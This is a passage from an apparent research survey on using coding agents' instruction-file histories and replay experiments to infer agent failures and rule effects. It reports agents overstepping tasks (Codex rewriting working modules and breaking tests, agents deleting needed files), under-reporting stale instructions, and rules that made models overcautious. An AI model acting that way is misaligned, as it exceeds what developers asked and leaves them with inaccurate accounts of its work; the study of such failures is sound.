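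Chakrabarti's best observational evidence is that rule authors deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people did, and 1.16 times as often as they deleted other people's rules in the same section and commit. A change in requirements would affect a rule regardless of who wrote it, but authors are more likely to know the reasons for their own rules. They may also just feel freer to delete their own text.

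The direction of the result is more certain than the exact numbers. The model assumes that the hazard falls by the same proportion at every commit, which would give a slope of −0.222 on a logarithmic scale. The measured slope across all repositories and the first 50 commits was only −0.043. If $b$ were 0.043 and $s$ stayed the same, about 19% of rules would last indefinitely, instead of 74.5%. A new fit would also change $s$, so 19% is not a better estimate, but the gap is wide enough to make 74.5% too unreliable for correcting a count of rules.

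### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti directly tested the effect of losing the reasons for rules, using IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. He hid the requirements and had one model write responses while another maintained its prompt. In each round, the maintainer received vague complaints, such as that the number of sentences was wrong, and could add or delete rules. It had no memory of earlier rounds. In one version, it could leave its successors comments recording the failure behind each rule and what would prove the rule mistaken. The writing model never saw these comments.

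After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the prompts without comments had 6.6 rules, 211.3% more than the original instructions, and those with comments had 2.2, or 1.4% more. Comments kept the prompts short, but both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, about half as many as the original instructions met.

The experiment is good evidence that losing the reasons for rules can make the rules pile up. It can't show how much of the growth on GitHub comes from lost reasons, because its tasks needed only two or three rules each and their requirements never changed. On GitHub, files that had ever contained a reason were a third less likely to go through a mass rewrite, but this may be because careful maintainers both explain their rules and prune them.

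Without comments, stronger maintainers let the prompts grow more in a shorter run of the experiment. The excess was 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 572% with Claude Opus 5. If the same happens in repositories, growth could be a misleading sign of failures, because instruction files could grow faster as the agents that maintain them improve, even while those agents make fewer mistakes.

### Counting additions instead of surviving rules

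A snapshot of today's files mixes failures from different periods. Suppose an older model often invented import paths, and developers wrote 100 rules against it. Newer models don't do this, so nobody writes such rules any more. Agents now delete temporary files that people need, and developers have written 50 rules against that. If the first group of rules is 20 commits old and the second is 5, the survival figures in the table above imply that about 75 of the first group and 41 of the second remain. Ranking failures by these counts would put one that no longer happens well ahead of one that does. A count of recent additions would show no rules about import paths and 50 about deleted files.

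Chakrabarti's lifetimes include those of build commands and style rules, so corrective rules alone may last longer or shorter. In a close parallel, computer security teams write rules to detect attacks and then add exclusions to silence false alarms. Each exclusion is a correction, much like the lines DPDK's developers added to stop AI reviewers from repeating an objection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) tracked 1,584 added exclusions and found that 1,381 were still in place. The true number may be higher, because the test for removal compares counts and can mistake the removal of one exclusion for that of another.

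The date a rule was added is therefore more informative than its presence, though additions can mislead too. Projects rarely add the same rule twice, so the number of additions falls as the rule spreads. A better measure divides new additions by the number of projects that didn't already have the rule. If 200 of 1,000 projects add a rule in one half-year and 160 of the remaining 800 add it in the next, the count drops by a fifth but the rate stays at 20%, so the drop is not evidence that the failure has become rarer. Projects that started after a model's release are especially useful because their developers wrote every rule while that model was available, although they may have copied some from older projects.

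Mass rewrites should be treated separately, because someone who removes 52 rules at once has probably not considered each one. The removal of any one of those rules is therefore poor evidence that the failure it addressed has stopped. Chakrabarti tested 11 files by having a model carry out tasks with the versions from before and after a rewrite. The model satisfied the rewritten file's rules in 42.1% of cases with the old version and in 37.5% with the new one. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the rewrites may well have cut text that was still useful.

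The rules that developers restore after a rewrite are more revealing. When an addition repeated a rule that the file had once contained, a rewrite had removed the original 60% of the time. Developers may have restored some of these rules because agents made the old mistakes again. But someone may also have pasted back an old section, or an agent may have generated the same standard advice twice. Restored rules are still a good place to look for recurring failures.

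### Deletions after a new model

An outsider can rarely tell why a developer deleted a single rule. Of the 1,540 rule changes that Cai and colleagues studied, 296 were deletions. Only 26 of these (8.8%) had a clear reason, compared with 39.0% of additions and modifications. Only nine of the 511 changes with a clear reason were pruning, which includes removing rules that better models have made unnecessary. Cai and colleagues don't report how many of the nine were of this kind. Developers made three other deletions in response to a failure.

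Developers may also delete a rule while the failure continues. Security rules seldom changed in these projects, but 61.9% of the 21 changes were deletions, as were 65.2% of the 23 changes to performance rules. Cai and colleagues suggest that vague rules of this kind make models overcautious, so developers drop them and rely on testing and code-scanning tools. If so, agents may write insecure code as often as before, and the tools catch it. However, there were so few changes that a clean-up in one or two projects could account for much of the pattern.

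A deletion soon after a model's release more strongly suggests that the new model doesn't need the rule, especially if someone ran tests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One of the old rules told Claude to write no code comments by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new instruction is to match the style of the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

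This is much better evidence than most repositories contain, because it includes the old rule, the reason for it and a test. But the test covered all the deletions together, so one failure could have returned without affecting the overall result. Anthropic had other reasons to cut, too. Some rules conflicted with what users asked for, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an Anthropic employee saying that examples "tend to constrain" the new models. So a developer may delete a rule because it has started to do harm, whether or not the original failure would come back.

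Without an explanation from the developer, even an expert has to guess why a rule was removed. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) compared two versions of the instructions for Anthropic's chat assistant. The newer version omits a rule against words such as "genuinely", which Willison wrote was "presumably" because the new model no longer overused them. It also omits a statement that Donald Trump is president. The reason for that removal is clearer, because the new model's knowledge extends to January 2026, a year after the inauguration.

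The timing of deletions can also mislead in ordinary repositories. Anthropic's article also recommends a command that helps users trim their CLAUDE.md files and skills. If many developers deleted rules in late July 2026, they may have been following this advice without noticing any change in how agents behaved. One check would be to compare deletions of rules about agents' conduct with deletions of facts about the project, such as the location of a folder. A general clean-up would remove some of both, while an improvement in the model should mainly lead developers to delete rules about conduct.

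Tests can separate these explanations better than dates can. The replays in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* suggest that newer models no longer need some rules. *Cortex* (2026) found that two of four items in a harness could be removed under a stronger model, although its pruning test was right on only six of eight items with known answers. Where nobody has run such a test, a deletion is most persuasive if it lasts. If a project drops a rule after changing models, keeps giving agents the same kind of work and never restores the rule, the failure may well have stopped. That inference is reasonable for a command that visibly fails, but much weaker for a failure that is easy to miss, such as a loosened test.

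## Comparing agents' work before and after a rule is added

A researcher can find the commit that added a rule and check agents' work from before and after it against the rule. For the rule "Use environment variables for all API keys and configuration", for example, the researcher would look for keys written into the code. If agents often did this before the rule was added, the failure was real, whatever prompted the developer to write the rule. If they seldom did it afterwards, the rule may have helped.

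Compliance is the share of checkable cases in which an agent's work follows a written rule. Cai and colleagues compared compliance before and after 160 rule changes and found a large rise, but much of it could have had other causes.

### How Cai and colleagues measured compliance

Most of the 1,540 rule changes that Cai and colleagues had collected were unsuitable for this comparison.

| Step | Changes left |
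|---|---|
| Start with all the changes | 1,540 |
| Drop 296 deletions, and 167 changes in categories that leave nothing to check in the files | 1,077 |
| Keep rules that a simple script could check, such as naming conventions | 281 |
| Drop rules with no usable commits on one side, or with another change to the same rule close by | 244 |
| Drop rules with nothing to check on one side | 160 |

For each remaining rule, Cai and colleagues looked at up to five commits before the change and up to five after it, skipping commits that touched more than 50 files or 2,000 lines. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each commit separately on whether the rule applied and, if so, whether the commit followed it. They inspected the results by hand but don't report how often a person agreed with the model.

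Average compliance rose 22.99 percentage points, from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% after it. The rise varied a lot by category. Compliance went from 33.33% to 98.15% for rules on managing dependencies and rose by 52.73 points for rules on testing strategy. It rose by only 7.25 points for code style and 3.33 for system architecture, but both had started at around 70%. Compliance with documentation rules started at 33.75% and still rose by only 6.25 points. Some of these categories may contain as few as five rules, so the ranking is rough.

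Compliance peaked at 76.03% in the commit that contained the rule change and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after it. Cai and colleagues suggest that rules go stale and that a growing context weakens the model's attention. But each session starts with a fresh context, so context growth can't easily explain a decline across many sessions. Cai and colleagues also point out that developers are working on exactly what the rule covers when they change it. That alone may explain the pattern, because developers would return to ordinary work in the later commits.

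The 160 rules aren't typical, because each had to be checkable by a script. Cai and colleagues evaluated 30 of the rules they had excluded and found a similar rise of 19.84 points. This makes it less likely that picking checkable rules inflated the result, but it doesn't show what caused the rise.

### Other reasons for compliance to rise

Cai and colleagues don't claim that the rules caused the improvement. They note that developers may have adjusted the code by hand in or around the commit that added the rule. Some of their rules also describe a lasting state of the project, such as "One package per directory, main package in cmd/". If a developer moves the main package into that folder while adding the rule, later commits can pass the check even if the agent works as it did before.

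A rule may also introduce a new convention, in which case earlier work that doesn't follow it was not a failure. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) tested 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which other parts or libraries, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One project told agents not to import the interface library MUI because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. A before-and-after comparison would record this as an improvement, but the earlier imports followed the project's previous convention.

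Low compliance before a rule was added doesn't by itself show that agents were failing. Ghimire and Damian conclude that the broken rules in their study don't look like reactions to agents' mistakes. A researcher can partly address this by checking when the code that breaks the rule appeared and whether the project already had a different convention.

Cai and colleagues couldn't establish whether a person or an agent wrote each commit, even in projects that developers described as built with AI. In Ghimire and Damian's broader sample, only 23% of the 7,480 commits that could have broken a rule showed signs of an agent. If people wrote most of the commits before a rule was added and agents wrote most of those after, or the reverse, the comparison would partly measure the difference between people and agents.

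### How a rule can seem to work without any effect

Developers tend to add corrective rules after an agent has performed badly, as toolmakers advise. A bad run is partly bad luck, so the next few commits will usually be better even if the rule does nothing, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose that each commit has a 60% chance of following some convention, regardless of the other commits and of any rule. A developer adds a rule only after a run of five commits in which at most two comply. Such runs are common:

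| Compliant commits out of five | Chance | Compliance in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 40% |

Together, these outcomes have a probability of 31.7%. Average compliance in the runs that lead to a rule is therefore

$$\frac{0.010 \times 0 + 0.077 \times 0.2 + 0.230 \times 0.4}{0.317} \approx 0.34$$

After the rule is added, compliance is 60%, as it always was. The comparison shows a rise of 26 points, slightly more than Cai and colleagues found, although the rule had no effect.

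How much of the reported 23-point rise this could explain depends on how many of the 160 rules developers added after a bad run. Suppose true compliance was 72% throughout, in line with the reported figure for the period after the change. The same calculation then gives about 36% compliance in the runs before each such rule, a false rise of 36 points. If developers added the remaining rules at random times, about 64% of all the rules would have had to follow a bad run to produce the whole 23 points. If only 6.26% did, which is the share of corrections among the changes with a clear reason, the overall false rise would be about two points.

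Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result unless most of the rules were corrections. But selection is a more serious problem for someone studying agent failures than it was for Cai and colleagues, because the better a researcher isolates corrective edits, the more of the sample follows a bad run and the larger the false rise becomes.

Checking earlier commits would help to reveal this. In the example, compliance averages 34% over the five commits just before the rule, but 60% over the commits before those. If compliance was normal for a long time, dropped just before the rule and then recovered, chance could easily be responsible. In Cai and colleagues' data, compliance stayed between 39.13% and 50.45% throughout the five commits before the change. Five commits are too few to tell whether that was a long-standing problem or a bad run that happened to cover all five.

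### How often agents follow rules already in the file

A different approach is to look only at work done while a rule was in force. This shows how often agents break written rules, but not whether the rule changed anything. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. They combined Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' instruction files with commits from AIDev, keeping only those with strong evidence that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex was the author. They then linked each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time, so that an agent wasn't blamed for breaking a rule added later.

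According to *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), AIDev's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 30, 2025. The results therefore come from agents much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

Voria and colleagues could check only a small part of what the files contain.

| Stage | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Candidates that a language model extracted | 14,902 |
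| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also call for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave evidence in the changed files | 6,552 |
| Have a script that passed the acceptance tests | 4,123 |
| Apply to at least one agent commit | 2,053 |

The requirement for visible evidence excludes many of the rules that matter most here. An instruction to run the linter before committing is clear, but the resulting files don't show whether the agent ran it. Instructions about building and running the project made up 8.8% of the explicit, actionable instructions but only 2.9% of those that leave evidence. The comparison therefore can't test most rules about checking work before declaring it done, the most common specific subject in Zarzycki's census.

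For each remaining instruction, a model wrote ten scripts to check whether commits followed it, and ten pairs of invented commits to test the scripts. Each pair had one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it passed at least two of these tests and another script largely agreed with it. They then ran the accepted scripts on real commits that touched a relevant type of file, which gave 18,594 checks.

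By this measure, agents followed the average rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. But few rules were near that average, because agents always followed 54.4% of the rules when they applied and never followed 37.3%. Agents complied more with rules on implementation details (63.6%) than with rules on testing (49.2%), and this was the only difference between categories that held up when the researchers dropped rules with few applicable commits. Copilot's compliance rate was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, but the three agents worked in different projects under different rules.

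Thin evidence accounts for some of the all-or-nothing pattern, because half of the rules had three or fewer applicable commits. But among rules with at least five, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents followed every rule 60% of the time at random, the chance that five commits would all comply or all fail is only

$$0.6^5 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.09$$

The outcome therefore depends largely on something about each rule or the script that checks it. Errors in the scripts are a plausible cause. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction said. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction as a requirement, which could make a script fail every commit. The scripts also checked the whole of each changed file, so an agent that edited one line in a file full of old violations could have been marked as breaking the rule. Other errors make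 agents look more compliant than they are, because many scripts report compliance when they find nothing to check. The 37.3% is best read as the share of rules worth investigating, not the share that agents ignore.

If the pattern is real, it also makes the selection example less realistic. The false rise comes from rules that agents follow some of the time, because agents that always break a rule don't improve by luck after a bad run, and agents that always follow it don't have bad runs. A realistic figure for the false rise is therefore probably smaller than 26 points.

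Ghimire and Damian's measurements look very different because their study counted only imports that a commit newly added. They confirmed rule breaks in five of 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) and nine of 5,752 other commits (0.16%). Many of the commits probably added no relevant import, so these figures don't show that agents obeyed the rules more than 99% of the time when they could have broken them. Rates from the two studies can't be compared until both count the occasions when an agent could have broken a rule.

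Voria and colleagues also point out that they never observed what an agent would have done without the instruction. An agent may do what a rule requires by default. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports a controlled test in which GPT-5.5 ran verification checks even without the policy requiring them, while GPT-5.3-Codex did not.

### Which controls would help

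The most useful addition would be a group of similar repositories that never adopted the rule. Researchers already study the adoption of coding tools this way. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses the Git history of Cursor's rule files to date each project's adoption of Cursor, then compares the adopters with projects that looked equally likely to adopt it but never did. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters:

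$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{rule}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no rule}}$$

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that projects that added the rule and projects that didn't would have changed by the same amount without it. Improvements that affect every project, such as a new model, then cancel out.

For corrective rules, the comparison projects must also have had a similar bad run. In the example above, an ordinary project without the rule has 60% compliance before and after, so comparing against it would still give the useless rule an estimated effect of 26 points. A project that had the same bad run but added no rule goes from 34% to 60%, so comparing against it correctly gives an estimate of zero.

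Matching projects on size and popularity leaves other differences too. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares projects that adopted coding agents with matched controls. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the adopters by whether they had committed any configuration for AI tools. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% in those without configuration and by 27% in those with it. The authors warn that the second group may have had more disciplined developers or better models. Timing is also a problem, because only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed their first configuration file before the month the agent arrived.

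Comparing agents within one project avoids many of these differences. If a developer adds a rule to CLAUDE.md but not to the file that Copilot reads, and both agents keep working on the project, Copilot's commits show what happened without the rule. But the developer may have chosen CLAUDE.md because Claude Code had recently made more mistakes than usual, so the comparison should also account for both agents' earlier work.

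Whichever comparison group they use, researchers should leave out the commit that adds the rule, count only work they can attribute to an agent, and check only the lines the agent changed. These steps would shrink an already small sample. Ghimire and Damian estimate they would need about 54,000 relevant commits, seven times as many as they had, to reliably detect a difference as large as the one they saw between agent-assisted and other work.

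## Testing a recorded failure by running the agent again

A researcher can make a comparison project instead of looking for one. In a replay, an agent repeats the failed task in two copies of the same repository, one with the rule that developers wrote in response to the failure and one without it. The code and the task are identical, so any difference in the results comes from the rule or from chance. A replay with a newer model can also show whether the failure still happens.

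### How to set up a replay

Take the team that wrote a rule about its security allowlist after an agent left a new internal web client off the list. To replay that failure, a researcher would:

1. Restore the repository to a commit that predates both the rule and the agent's original attempt.
2. Make a second copy and add only the rule, leaving out anything else that the team changed in the same commit.
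3. Delete later commits and the link to the online repository from both copies, and give both the same neutral commit message.
4. Give the agent the original request in a fresh session, check afterwards whether the new client is on the allowlist, and do this many times in each copy.
5. Repeat the runs with the model that originally failed and with newer ones.

Step 3 matters because an agent that read a commit message such as "Add rule after agent forgot allowlist" would know what to watch for. If the project is public, the agent might also find the later version online. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the history and the remote link from their test repositories, let agents use the web, and checked by hand that none had looked up the solution. The rule may still be in a newer model's training data, which the researcher can't change.

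The agent must receive the rule in one copy and have no way to find it in the other. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) removed AGENTS.md from the working folder in every condition and supplied the text separately, so agents couldn't find it while browsing. Notes from earlier runs can also reveal the rule, so in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's auto memory and used a separate configuration folder for each condition.

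The original request is the hardest thing to restore because public histories seldom include it. A researcher usually has to reconstruct it from an issue or a pull request, and may leave out whatever triggered the failure. Step 5 therefore includes the model that originally failed. If that model repeatedly fails again and a newer one doesn't, the change of model probably explains the difference. If neither fails, the replay hasn't reproduced the incident, so the newer model's success is not evidence of improvement.

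### Five replayed failures

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five failures chosen from a ledger of 118 in a personal repository of documents and scripts. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did each task three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
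| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a Git reset | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the real running time | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of them, the recorded failure didn't occur with or without its fix. In the other, the agent got the skill counts wrong again. With the check in place, its first attempt to commit failed, and the error message listed the wrong lines and the true count. The agent then corrected those lines.

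The title's claim that lessons outlive their failures is stronger than these results support, at least for written rules. Only two of the five fixes were written rules, and the agent declined the task in every run that tested one of them. The other rule was to check the newest log entry first, which Sonnet 5.5 did in all six runs, including the three without the rule.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges that the em-dash and reset tasks don't show that their fixes are unnecessary. Both copies contained a written ban on em-dashes, so that comparison tested only the extra check. In the reset task, the agent saved the notes to a separate file and never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block.

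The agent declined all six runs of the time-estimate task and one run of the skill-count task because the replay didn't simulate the date. The agent read the computer's real date, October 19, which made deadlines in the restored repository look close, and another instruction told it to stop and ask before doing non-essential work near a deadline. A simulated clock would prevent this. Replays of public software may have a similar problem, because installing packages today can bring in versions that didn't exist when the agent failed.

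Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also ran two of the tasks on other models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 wrote em-dashes in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote none in 12. This is the pattern that improving models would produce, but chance could easily produce it too. If all 24 letters were equally likely to contain an em-dash, both cases would fall among the older models' letters 24% of the time:

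$$\frac{12}{24} \times \frac{11}{23} \approx 0.24$$

The rule on time estimates made no visible difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. So a rule may never have worked, and a researcher who tested only the newest model could wrongly conclude that it had become obsolete.

The original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Antigravity, Google's coding agent, whereas the main replay used Sonnet. A run without the failure could therefore reflect a difference between model families as well as progress over time.

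### What a few clean runs can show

If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A failure that occurs half the time would still produce three clean runs one time in eight. To find which rates $n$ clean runs exclude at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rates excluded |
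|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

Three clean runs therefore rule out only failures that happen most of the time. Developers have good reason to write a rule against a failure that happens in one task out of ten, but three runs would miss it 73% of the time.

Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 runs with no failures, or 93 runs with one failure. The 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 59 would cost about $7. Larger software tasks cost more. Gloaguen and colleagues paid $1.15 to $1.33 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own benchmark, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $70–80.

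Showing that a rule helps takes more runs. If the failure rate is 10% without the rule and 2% with it, a researcher would need roughly 140 runs in each copy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. In the replay's clearest result, the agent failed in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs with it. Even that result would arise by chance one time in ten if the check did nothing. The log makes it more convincing, because it records the check rejecting the commit and the agent then fixing the counts.

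The same arithmetic applies to field observations. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, the source of the allowlist rule, reports that none of the mistakes covered by its rules recurred in 11 recorded sessions. Even if every session had given the agent a chance to repeat a particular mistake, 11 clean sessions would rule out only recurrence rates above 24%. The paper also has no sessions without the rules for comparison.

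Repeating one task 59 times measures the failure rate only for that task, and tasks can differ enormously. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that an agent must fix well enough to pass tests. In pilot runs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 always solved 47% of the tasks and never solved 27%. Spreading the runs over many tasks that call for the same rule would be better than repeating the original one.

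### Whether instructions change what agents do

Larger experiments have tested instructions without tying them to particular incidents. They suggest how much difference researchers should expect to find in a replay, and that amount depends mainly on what they measure.

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the agent follows the instruction. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With the instruction in a 250-line CLAUDE.md, it added the comment to 67.7% of 529 functions. Because the baseline was zero, the instruction clearly caused the change. The commit histories that Voria and colleagues studied don't show what agents would have done without a rule.

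McMillan ran 1,650 sessions and varied the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file and 64.0% in a 500-line one, so the results don't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, at least for an instruction this simple. The task mattered far more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar.

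Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, which McMillan noticed only after collecting the data. On the analytics page, the agent marked 98% of the component-file functions that were among the first three functions, but only 14% of those that came sixteenth or later. Replaying a short task could therefore miss a failure that appears late in a long session.

Wang and colleagues came closer to replaying real edits. They compared the first and last versions of public skills on requests written by a language model. Each request needed a rule that had been added since the first version, but didn't mention it. Across 16 open-weight models, the share of answers that contained the required command or path rose from about 25% with the old version to 66% with the new one. Copying a command into an answer is easy, so they also had four agents carry out 80 tasks. With the new version, the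 share of runs in which an agent took the required action rose by 23 percentage points on average. About half of that gain remained when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in ordinary use.

Most of the gain in single answers came from rules about things the old skill had never mentioned. Those rules raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, while rules about things it already mentioned raised it by about 8 points. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points.

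Older and newer models gained about equally from the added rules. The replay, in which a newer model avoided an old mistake without help, involved a different kind of rule. A better model may check the latest log entry without being told to, but it can't use a project's private command unless someone gives it the name or it finds the name in the repository. Rules that supply missing information should therefore stay useful for longer than rules that correct misbehaviour, although there is very little evidence about how long the corrective rules stay useful.

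The skill experiment also provides little evidence about prohibitions. Wang and colleagues needed rules that a program could check by looking for particular text, so their filter kept only 17% of candidate lines, and relatively few of those were prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues tested prohibitions directly by giving Claude Code 18 general rules and removing one at a time, using 35 tasks that it solved only some of the time. Removing any one of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than five points, while removing any one of four positive instructions raised it by more than five. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference.

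Only one of these results was statistically significant by itself, a drop of seven solved tasks when the agent ran without the rule against refactoring unrelated code. But with 18 rules tested, chance could produce at least one result that strong up to about 28% of the time. The split between prohibitions and positive instructions also disappears if only changes of more than ten points count.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent had reliably solved before. The rule against installing new dependencies had seemed helpful in the full set, but here it was among the three worst, breaking four tasks. When the agent repeated the 17 tasks without any rules, it failed two. At that failure rate, two or three of the 18 rules would break at least four tasks by chance. The advice to prefer prohibitions is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish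 it.

Their most surprising result is that randomly chosen rule files did as well as expert-written ones. On 58 tasks, the agent solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either set. All seven kinds of rule file they tried beat having no rules, which they treat as evidence that simply having rules helps. However, all seven comparisons used the same 50.0% baseline, so one unlucky set of runs without rules could have made every file look good. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent averaged 60.3% without rules. Only two of the seven files scored above that average, and four scored below it.

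Gloaguen and colleagues found even less effect on success. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance. Model-generated files lowered success slightly and raised costs by 20–23%.

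The files affected the agents' behavior. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost.

| Study | Outcome | Change with the instruction or file |
|---|---|---|
| McMillan | Adds the requested comment | +68 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Names the required command or path in an answer | +41 points |
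| Wang and colleagues | Takes the required action | +23 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Produces a correct result, judged by people | +10 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Passes the task's tests | +7 to +14 points, none significant alone |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Passes the task's tests, with a developer's file | +2.4%, not significant |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the table can't show exactly how fast the effect shrinks. But their results are compatible. An instruction reliably changes the behaviour it names, and much of that change doesn't affect whether the task's tests pass. A rule against committing without permission, for example, could work perfectly and still not make the code more correct.

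A replay should therefore check for the recorded failure itself. In the allowlist example, the new client might work and pass every test while still missing from the list. The task also has to need the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate from a hand-labelled sample that only about 25% of later commits in the area a rule covers need it. If the rule has no effect on the rest, a 23-point effect on the commits that need it would average about 6 points across tasks chosen at random from that area.

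### When the instruction file causes the failure

An agent can also fail by following its instruction file. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which a stale instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. The new code followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices between the two conventions and followed the existing code in 4.2%.

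Claude Code told the user about the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 final replies. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the way models rank their inputs. Models receive the instruction file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which developers train them to trust less so that text hidden in a file can't control them. To test this, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation conflicted with them, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting modules.

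The sentence wouldn't suit every project, because sometimes the file is right and the code is out of date. In the project that was phasing out the interface library MUI, for example, an agent that always followed the existing code would have kept adding MUI. Following the file over the code is therefore a failure only when the file is outdated, and a researcher needs the project's history to tell which of the two is out of date.

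Stale files can also cause trouble that nobody notices. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, published in November 2026, Mehtiyev and colleagues took a stale line from each of three real projects and had agents fix 22 bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed. The 732 runs used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agents used the stale test command in nearly every run and the stale procedure in 55 of 80 runs. They used the stale code location in none of 84 runs, because those tasks never required it.

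The stale test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the shell reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its fix tested nothing. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring only whether they fixed it would have missed the problem. Sonnet also made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, though the researchers treat that difference as exploratory.

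Agents acted on a stale path in 133 runs but pointed out the mismatch in their final response in only 21. They never recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The request was only to fix a bug, so Mehtiyev and colleagues don't count this as a failure to do the task. But the stale line remained for the next session, and in most cases the developer wouldn't have learned about it.

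If a developer updates a stale path in an instruction file, that edit should count as a repair to the file, not as a correction of the agent, even though agents may have wasted effort on the old path for months. The lack of an update doesn't show that agents had no trouble with the path. Other edits to the file don't show that someone checked the line either, since the three stale lines had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits to their files.

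A developer can also add a rule that makes a problem caused by the file look like the agent's fault. After one of the Codex rewrites, a developer might add "Do not refactor existing modules", which looks like a response to an agent exceeding its task. After a test run that tested nothing, a developer might add "Always verify your work before reporting success". The second case is especially worrying because rules about verification are so common. Both rules would be responses to real events, but a researcher who read only the new line would get the cause wrong.

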